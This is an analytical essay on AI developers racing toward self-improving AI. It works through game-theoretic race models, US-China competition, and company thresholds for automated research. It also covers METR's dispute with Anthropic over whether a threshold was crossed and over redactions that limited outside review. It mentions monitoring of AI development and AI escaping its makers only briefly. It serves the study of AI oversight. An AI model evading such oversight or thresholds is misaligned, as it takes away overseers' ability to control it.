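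For a developer with no competitors, 23% is an upper bound. The calculation assumes that all growth stops for six weeks, but customers would keep finding new uses for the existing models. Smaller research projects would also continue, as they did at Anthropic, and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Todd also doubted that there was enough computing power for Anthropic to keep up its fastest growth. If a developer is short of chips, a new model adds less revenue because the developer can't serve all the extra customers. Competition could make the loss larger, since customers who leave for another developer may not come back.

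Even a loss of 23% would reduce the company's value by a much smaller percentage, because the developer would reach each level of revenue only six weeks late. Suppose investors discount future profits at 10% a year, so they value $110 next year the same as $100 now. If every future profit arrives six weeks late, the company's value falls by 1 − 1.1^(−6/52), or about 1.1%, which is roughly $16 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The true cost would be somewhat higher, since suppliers would still expect payment on the original dates.

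That is a lot of money, but a selfish shareholder might still find it worth paying. The delay would pay for itself if six more weeks of safety work lowered the chance of a failure that would destroy the company by slightly more than one percentage point, though nobody can measure whether it would. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat for a 1% higher chance" of surviving AI. On these assumptions, the delay would cost him about 1% of their value.

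### Reasons to doubt the gains

The gains may be smaller than investors hope. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs analysts expect 2030 to be the first full year in which it takes in more cash than it spends, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. thezvi, however, considers the company profitable, partly because it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Other investors worry about cheaper models that anyone can download. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances.

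The gains from automating research may also be smaller than expected. OpenAI expects that the tasks AI does worst will take up more and more of its researchers' time, and that computing power may become a tighter limit. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Most of the evidence for large gains comes from companies that profit when people believe in those gains, as the Israeli news site Srugim points out in *חוקרים טוענים*. OpenAI set the goal for its research intern, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, according to Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026). Dean claims that Discovery Loop is at least ten times as productive per person as anything his team has seen elsewhere, but does not say which measures he used. He also reports more than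 5,000 "automated improvement loops" but does not say how many improved anything. Recursive had published no concrete technical results when it announced its $650 million, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

Even a warning can work as advertising, because investors learn from it how powerful the product may become. The Miami Herald notes that Anthropic published its June essay on self-improvement three days after confidentially filing to sell shares. But the timing is weak evidence of insincerity. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety five years earlier, and talk of human extinction may deter investors as easily as it attracts them. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. That decision may have cost OpenAI money, although other companies were also waiting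 because markets were unsettled.

Developers act on the gains they expect, so an inflated forecast gives executives who believe it as much reason to build as an accurate one would. Executives who privately doubt the forecast but have used it to sell shares still have to show investors progress.

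## How does competition change the choice?

A six-week delay might cost a developer about 1% of its value if it has no competitors, and is likely to cost more if a competitor can take its customers. The delay may also make the developer little safer, because the competitor could build the system that the developer was afraid to build. This weakens the argument from reluctance more than the lost money does, since someone who fears a rival AI wants nobody to build one.

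According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

### A game for two developers

Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to hold or to go, where going means letting AI build its own successors as fast as possible. If both hold, each gains 4. If only one goes, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them D. If both go, each gains 5, and the chance of disaster rises to 12% because both are in a hurry. A disaster replaces the gains, so for each developer:

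- going alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1D = 9 − 0.1D;
- holding while the other goes is worth −0.1D;
- going when the other goes too is worth 0.88 × 5 − 0.12D = 4.4 − 0.12D.

The table gives the value to one developer for three sizes of disaster.

| | D = 20 | D = 100 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It goes, the other holds | 7 | −1 | −21 |
| It holds, the other goes | −2 | −10 | −30 |
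| Both go | 2 | −7.6 | −31.6 |

When D is 20, going is better whatever the other developer does. Both therefore go and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 100, each developer does best by making the same choice as the other. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. When D is 300, holding is better even if the other goes, so neither developer needs a promise from the other.

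A developer that expects its competitor to hold compares 9 − 0.1D with 4, and goes if D is below 50. It would do the same if it had no competitor and could gain 4 by holding. If it is sure that the competitor will go, it goes whenever D is below 220. Competition has made it willing to risk a disaster more than four times as bad. It fears disaster as much as before, but most of the risk now exists whatever it does, and its own decision adds only two percentage points.

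In the assurance game, each developer's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to hold. With D at 100, holding is the better choice if the chance that the other holds is above about 32%. With D at 60, that chance has to be above 76%.

The developers may also disagree about D. A developer that estimates D at 20 will go ahead whatever the other does. A competitor that knows this and estimates D at 100 will go ahead too, because it expects to lose 7.6 on average by going ahead and 10 by holding back. One developer's low estimate is therefore enough to start a race that the other expects to leave it worse off, even if it wins the race.

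These payoffs are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for how high the chance of disaster must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a disaster and p the chance of one, and suppose that neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds. If the competitor doesn't build, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive only if p is below W/(W + D), the same limit as for a single developer.

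This formula does not include the harm from losing the race, so showing that coming second would be terrible does not show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of losing still matters because it raises the confidence each side needs in the other before it will hold back.

Martin thinks the AI companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. But a wish for assurance fits the assurance game better, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a developer that knew its competitors had stopped would gain more by continuing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but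 added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer from these answers that each company would prefer to slow down if the others did. That may be right, but an executive risks nothing by saying so when he expects nobody to test him.

### How careful would the competitors be?

Developers can also choose how carefully to proceed. The best-known model of this choice is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The teams choose only how many precautions to take, not whether to race.

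Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

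The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and another team's victory is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, on that extra chance. The benefit is εse/μ.
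2. If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. The cost is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that is more than 1. Having more teams lowers s because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. More enmity also lowers s, since each team then has more to gain by keeping the others from winning. A larger μ raises s because the race then depends more on differences in ability, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

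If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to limit its safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up s(1 − e), which is at least as good as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. This lets it be careful when its lead is large, but it takes almost no precautions when a competitor is right behind it.

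There is also a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks to make up for their weakness, while strong ones are more careful. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
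| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team without this knowledge is cautious because it might already be ahead, but it loses this reason for caution if it learns that it is weak or that the next team is close.

There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because they are less likely to all be weak. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

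An enmity of 1 is hard to believe if the disaster is human extinction, since few people at Anthropic can think that a safe and successful OpenAI would be as bad as everyone dying. But with μ = 2, five teams that know each other's capabilities still face a disaster risk of about 12% when enmity (e) is only 0.1, because the two most capable teams are often nearly equal.

The model is more useful for explaining why competitors cut corners than for predicting whether they will race, because it assumes that every team takes part. It also assumes that a team can always achieve complete safety (s = 1) by accepting a slower pace. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that no team can currently do this for the most advanced systems.

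### When luck, time and secrecy matter

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption in its model of a race between two states. The chance of winning instead rises smoothly with the size of the lead, and a number m sets how decisive a lead is. If one state leads by 0.5, it wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 10.

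Emery-Xu and colleagues partly reverse the finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. The paper finds that the first effect is usually stronger, and that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads decide the race. Some people who believe in an intelligence explosion expect small leads to be decisive, because a developer whose AI starts improving itself a few weeks early might gain a permanent lead. If progress is slower and depends more on luck, openness about capabilities probably makes a race safer.

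Both models treat the race as a single choice, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their pace while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would permanently end for both.

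Even such selfish firms sometimes restrain themselves. Suppose profits grow by 8% a year if both firms race, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If the firms slow to the pace of safety research, they give up 4 points of growth a year, so restraint is better for both once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 4% a year. But they may still race even when restraint would be better for both. At low risk, the firms only race. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can be stable, and only at high risk is racing no longer stable. The table for D shows the same order of games, though it was derived in a very different way.

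Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. In the model, a firm that secretly breaks away can build a larger lead before the other responds. AI developers use models internally before releasing them, so each has some reason to suspect its rivals of doing this. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, adds that restraint also depends on trust. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is in fact that reckless.

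*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in such games. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. An experimental game cannot reproduce a decision about human extinction, but the result suggests a danger that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In their model with public capabilities, the runner-up never wins, so its carelessness matters only as a threat. In a real race, a desperate runner-up might win, or cause a disaster while trying.

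### "If we don't, someone worse will"

OpenAI began with a version of this argument. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic gives a similar reason for existing. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the company's position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

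The argument can be valid, but only if a competitor will build the system anyway and less safely, and if the new developer's entry lowers the risk by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose a careless developer would cause a disaster with probability 20% and a careful one with probability 10%. The risk is 20% if the careful developer stays out, and averages 15% if it joins and wins half the time. But its entry also gives the careless developer a reason to hurry. If the extra haste adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21%, slightly worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. Joining reduces the risk only if haste adds less than 5 points.

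Nobody knows the real numbers. Anthropic has published safety research that might not exist without it, and other companies may have copied some of its precautions. It has also become a strong competitor to the company its founders thought was moving without enough care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on a third effect. They find that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety towards speed.

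The argument is also suspiciously easy to make. Every developer can believe it is the most careful one, but if they all do, most of them must be wrong. A developer that wanted the safest one to win would be willing to step aside for it. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to success before it did, and to start assisting that project. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each built highly capable systems and were still competing.

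Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has criticised the argument for years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race, in which weapons cost 1 unit and a country takes 10 from the other if it alone builds them. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then changes the game so that everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so building is never worthwhile. There is no reason to race to build something that would kill whoever builds it first, even if others are racing to build it.

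Few people think that disaster is certain, so Grace also averages the two games, as if the chance of disaster were 50%. Building alone is then worth −1, both building is worth −6 each, and holding while the other builds is worth −10. Each player does best to copy the other, so a player that knows the other will build should still build. At moderate risk, then, it isn't enough to reply that a race to disaster isn't worth winning. Grace's better point is that the other player's choice is not fixed. If both players would prefer that neither builds, it makes sense to talk to the other side before assuming the worst.

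Grace also gives an example in which a careful developer should go slowly even though its opponent is racing at full speed. An unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent is somewhat more likely to misuse a success. Full attention to safety would cut the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to zero. But half of its safety work also benefits the opponent, and in her model this help outweighs the lost chance of winning.

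This result depends heavily on the opponent using the safety work, as Grace's imagined critic points out. She claims only that the models are better than the intuition that someone else's speed is always a reason to go faster, and that claim seems right. A developer that wants to protect people from a careless competitor can give the competitor safer methods as well as try to beat it.

In a 2023 Time article, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. All of them could get there by walking carefully, but one sprints because he thinks Bob might, and that he would be more careful than Bob. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she distinguishes what people are doing from what is good for them. Even if several cities are racing to drag wooden horses through their gates, that doesn't make it wise for another city to bring in a bigger one.

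### Does the United States have to outrun China?

In American debates, "someone worse" usually means China. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country months behind on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do with their minds) could stay behind permanently. He thought that once both governments understood this, no agreement to hold back would be stable, because one side could too easily abandon it and race ahead.

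*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if he is right that a few months could decide everything, the race would also be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before that happens. A rushed project is also more likely to lose control of its AI, and even a successful one would put enough power in a few hands to endanger democracy at home. The paper concludes that the United States faces a trust dilemma. Its argument is strongest against people who assume both that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments put survival first. People who expect AI to bring large but ordinary economic gains need not accept the argument, but they also have less reason to race.

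Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, and they argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. If the American government announces a race to keep China from winning, it may help persuade China's leaders that they are in a race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to find out when each government would want to stop. Two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how the states judge the cost of a catastrophe, and on how far apart they are, there are four possible situations:

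- Both pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than anything it could gain.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but either would race if the other did.
- The leader pauses, because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

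The last case counts against the view that the leading country can end the race by its own restraint. More hopefully, the model also implies that a moratorium becomes rational out of self-interest as fear of losing control grows. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. But readers can check the reasoning, and a study from RAND, a policy research organisation with no such campaign, reaches a similar result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation is more stable when governments think AGI's dangers outweigh the advantage of being first, though countries may still race in that case.

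The governments' beliefs therefore matter, and the public evidence about them is mixed. The American government says openly that it is racing, and the White House called its AI action plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. China's "AI Plus" plan, published a month later, is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. The Chinese government also proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI that summer. Neither proposal describes a rush to build superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

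*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but cautions that outsiders can't easily tell what this means. Public plans in China or America can also hide secret ones. Still, the evidence that China wants to use AI widely without depending on America for it is stronger than the evidence that its government has decided to build superintelligence at any risk.

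Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a secret project could be further ahead. According to the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. If Epoch's estimate is roughly right, the leader could delay by six weeks and keep most of its lead, but it could not wait for years without losing it. The lead could also shrink if the laggard copies the leader's methods.

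America's lead over China also matters for competition within the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to each other than to most of their Chinese competitors, and each is under direct pressure to keep up with the other two. But China's progress gives them no reason to race one another, and fear of China is a better argument for keeping a lead than for going as fast as possible. If all three slowed by the same two months, none would lose ground to the others and, on Epoch's estimate, America would still be ahead.

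A government can misjudge its competitor, too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. He had good reason to worry at the time, which made his choice defensible. But the Americans continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the first bomb that July.

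Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. They recommend that it make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against other countries' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the two-developer game, such preparations would reduce what a side loses by holding while the other goes. They would help much less against a rival AI that had escaped from its makers, since it would threaten both countries wherever it was built.

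## Where does self-improvement begin?

A developer that wanted to stop short of self-improving AI, whatever its competitors did, would need to know where to stop. One argument holds that it can't know, because AI has been helping to build AI for years and no single step marks the beginning:

1. Using ordinary software to build AI is not self-improvement.
2. If a given amount of help from AI is not self-improvement, slightly more help isn't either.
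3. Enough small increases lead to an AI that builds its successor alone.
4. So developers will arrive there without taking any step that they had a reason to refuse.

This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which one grain of sand is not a heap, adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, and so there are no heaps. The version about self-improvement describes fairly well how AI companies have made their decisions, even though most people feel that such arguments contain a trick.

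### How each step looked at the time

One early step was to have AI models judge AI output. Developers used to pay people to pick the better of two answers from a model, then trained the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a model does much of this comparing itself, guided by a short list of principles. The company still wrote the principles. To the engineers, this was a cheaper way to label data, and it spared people from reading a lot of unpleasant text. The use of model-written training data, which Bubeck described at the launch of GPT-5, has a similarly practical explanation, since good text is scarce and a model can write more of it.

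Using AI to design chips looked even more ordinary, because engineers had already used software to lay out circuits for decades. In 2021, Google researchers reported that their AI could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took people months. Other researchers disputed whether it did better than existing commercial tools, but hardly anyone treated the dispute as a debate about whether AI should help make the chips that would train later AI.

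The loop became easier to see in May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Transformer describes it as a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those that train the models it runs on. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models suggest changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the models then suggest changes to the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

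Gemini had thus helped to train Gemini, which is literally self-improvement. But it would take about 70 savings of 1% to halve the training time, and engineers had been speeding up such calculations by hand for years. AlphaEvolve cut that work from weeks to days, and it would have been strange for the engineers to refuse a 1% saving because a language model had found it.

Coding agents then spread through the companies without anyone having to decide how much of the code AI should write. Google said in 2024 that AI was generating more than 25% of its new code, and Transformer puts Microsoft's figure at 20–30%. In 2025 Ege Erdil, whose start-up Mechanize makes training data for automating software engineering, still thought AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on its own. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. A manager at either time could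 have seen only a modest change from the previous quarter.

The same agents can also run experiments. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* quotes an Anthropic researcher who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still supply the ideas here, but they no longer need to choose between them before trying them.

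Letting an agent choose the experiments would be a further step, and it too can happen gradually. At first, the agent might propose ten experiments and a researcher picks three. Later, the agent ranks the ten and the researcher usually takes the top three. Eventually, the agent runs the top three unless somebody objects. At each stage, the researcher saves some time and can point to the agent's good record at the previous stage.

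By the summer of 2026, progress toward self-improvement had become a selling point. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, it announced that the model scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor on the company's "Recursive Self-Improvement Index", which measures how well a model can help build its successors.

Gains in research speed compound, so six teams that each make research 12% faster will together nearly double its pace.

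### Why a slope can still have a limit

Self-improvement has no natural starting point, but people can still choose where to stop. The argument from small steps fails because it depends on the assumption that they can stop only at a natural point. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49, yet towns set speed limits at 50. The limits save lives because a somewhat arbitrary line that everybody knows is much better than leaving each driver to decide how fast is too fast.

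The paradox works equally well in reverse. An AI that builds its successor alone is clearly self-improving. If taking away a little of its autonomy never changes that, then self-improvement had already begun in the 1950s, when the first programmer used a computer to write software. Since the same reasoning also implies that self-improvement never begins, developers can't use it to decide what to do in 2026.

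Developers who compare each step toward self-improvement only with the previous one can easily go too far, especially when each step brings a benefit. They can avoid this by setting a limit in advance, well short of the point of danger.

A speed limit on AI research needs a way to measure the speed, someone other than the developer to measure it, and consequences for developers who exceed it. Scientists and developers have proposed several limits, and most of them lack at least one of these.

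### The lines on offer

The simplest proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This included building new systems of similar or greater ability.

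Developers have written their own thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic's current threshold dates from July 2026. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if this is plausibly due to AI rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 each contain two levels.

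| | What it measures | Where the line falls | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Human approval and help | AI copies itself, improves itself or builds an equally able system without them | Nobody named |
| Anthropic | Pace of progress | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help to staff | Equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
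| OpenAI, "Critical" | Autonomy or pace | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of progress | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the rate of 2020–2024 | The company's own review councils |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Autonomy | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same |

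The Beijing line depends on human approval, so a laboratory where people approve every step could make ten years of progress in one without crossing it. A laboratory that let AI build its successors slowly but without supervision would cross it at once, yet might never reach Anthropic's line, which depends on pace. Anthropic's line is better for someone who mainly fears that safety research will fall behind, while the Beijing line is better for someone who mainly fears that AI will build a successor with goals nobody wanted.

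The thresholds based on pace also differ. A developer that made three years of progress in one would be well past Anthropic's threshold but far short of the fivefold speed that OpenAI called Critical. Even when two companies both refer to doubling, they may mean different things, because they measure from different periods. If a developer's models improved by 8 points a year on some index between 2020 and 2024, by 12 points a year just afterwards, and by 20 now, its pace has more than doubled since the first period (2.5 times) but not since the second (about 1.7 times).

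A doubling of the overall pace of progress is also a later warning than it might seem, because the pace rises much less than researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive to double the pace, so doubling their productivity would not trigger the warning.

The Beijing line is ambiguous. It forbids systems that are "able" to improve themselves without approval, so read literally it covers a capable system even if its developer prevents it from doing so. If it covers only what systems actually do, an employee who approves 200 requests a day with little thought may be enough to satisfy it. Scientists wrote it in a personal capacity, so no one is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

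### Had Anthropic's July models crossed the line?

A dispute in 2026 shows how such a threshold works in practice. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do the research entirely by itself.

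Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since February. It covered models up to 15 July, including an unreleased "Model 2" more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too well for the tests to tell them apart.

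On the threshold, Anthropic held that AI had significantly sped up its research progress, but "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they were plausibly already past Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

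Both positions can make sense without anyone having lied. A speed-up of 1.97 falls short of the doubling in the policy, but the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, and a company at 1.97 whose models are helping more each month would need a good reason not to expect 2. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2% anyway. METR put the speed-up for October at about 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

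With a range that wide, the burden of proof matters more than the number in the policy. If the range always has the same proportions, a company that acts only once it is confident that progress has doubled will wait until its best estimate is about 2.5, when the bottom of the range reaches 2. A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out a doubling will act when its best estimate is about 1.4. Both could truthfully say that their threshold is 2. An early warning should work the second way, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions, while missing a real doubling defeats the purpose of the threshold.

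Anthropic's position changed within days. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always recognised faster progress straight away and might fail to again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

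Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic also did not concede that METR was right about July. Still, less than three months after the August report, the company was by its own account past the threshold it had set. An early warning that close to the event leaves little time to prepare.

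Anthropic had planned to have certain protections in place by this point. Rodriguez lists security strong enough to protect its models from the world's best-resourced hackers, and monitoring of everything that happens inside its AI development. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications, although meeting a threshold should have automatic consequences. It also put off pre-training its next flagship model that month.

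### Who reads the speedometer

METR could challenge Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR wrote. In a separate METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a review of a different part of the August report. It removed nothing from that review, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the process changed none of their conclusions.

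Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was behind the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against telling the public, but it doesn't show that the company should control what an inspector may see or say, because inspectors can keep secrets. Banks also have secrets, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners.

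Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the company's public mission, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

All this makes Anthropic's threshold a weak limit, but it had some use. Because the company had written down a number, METR had something definite to dispute, and Anthropic had to tell investors when it thought it had passed it. A developer that had promised only to be careful could have avoided admitting anything over the same months.

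### The step that is left

Anthropic passed its threshold without automating the whole research process. The Indian Express reports that METR found people at the company still controlled the research and much of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Every leading developer now routinely uses AI to help with research, so it is too late to avoid this by refusing to begin. But a developer can keep its coding agents and still refuse to let AI choose the research, run it and judge the result.

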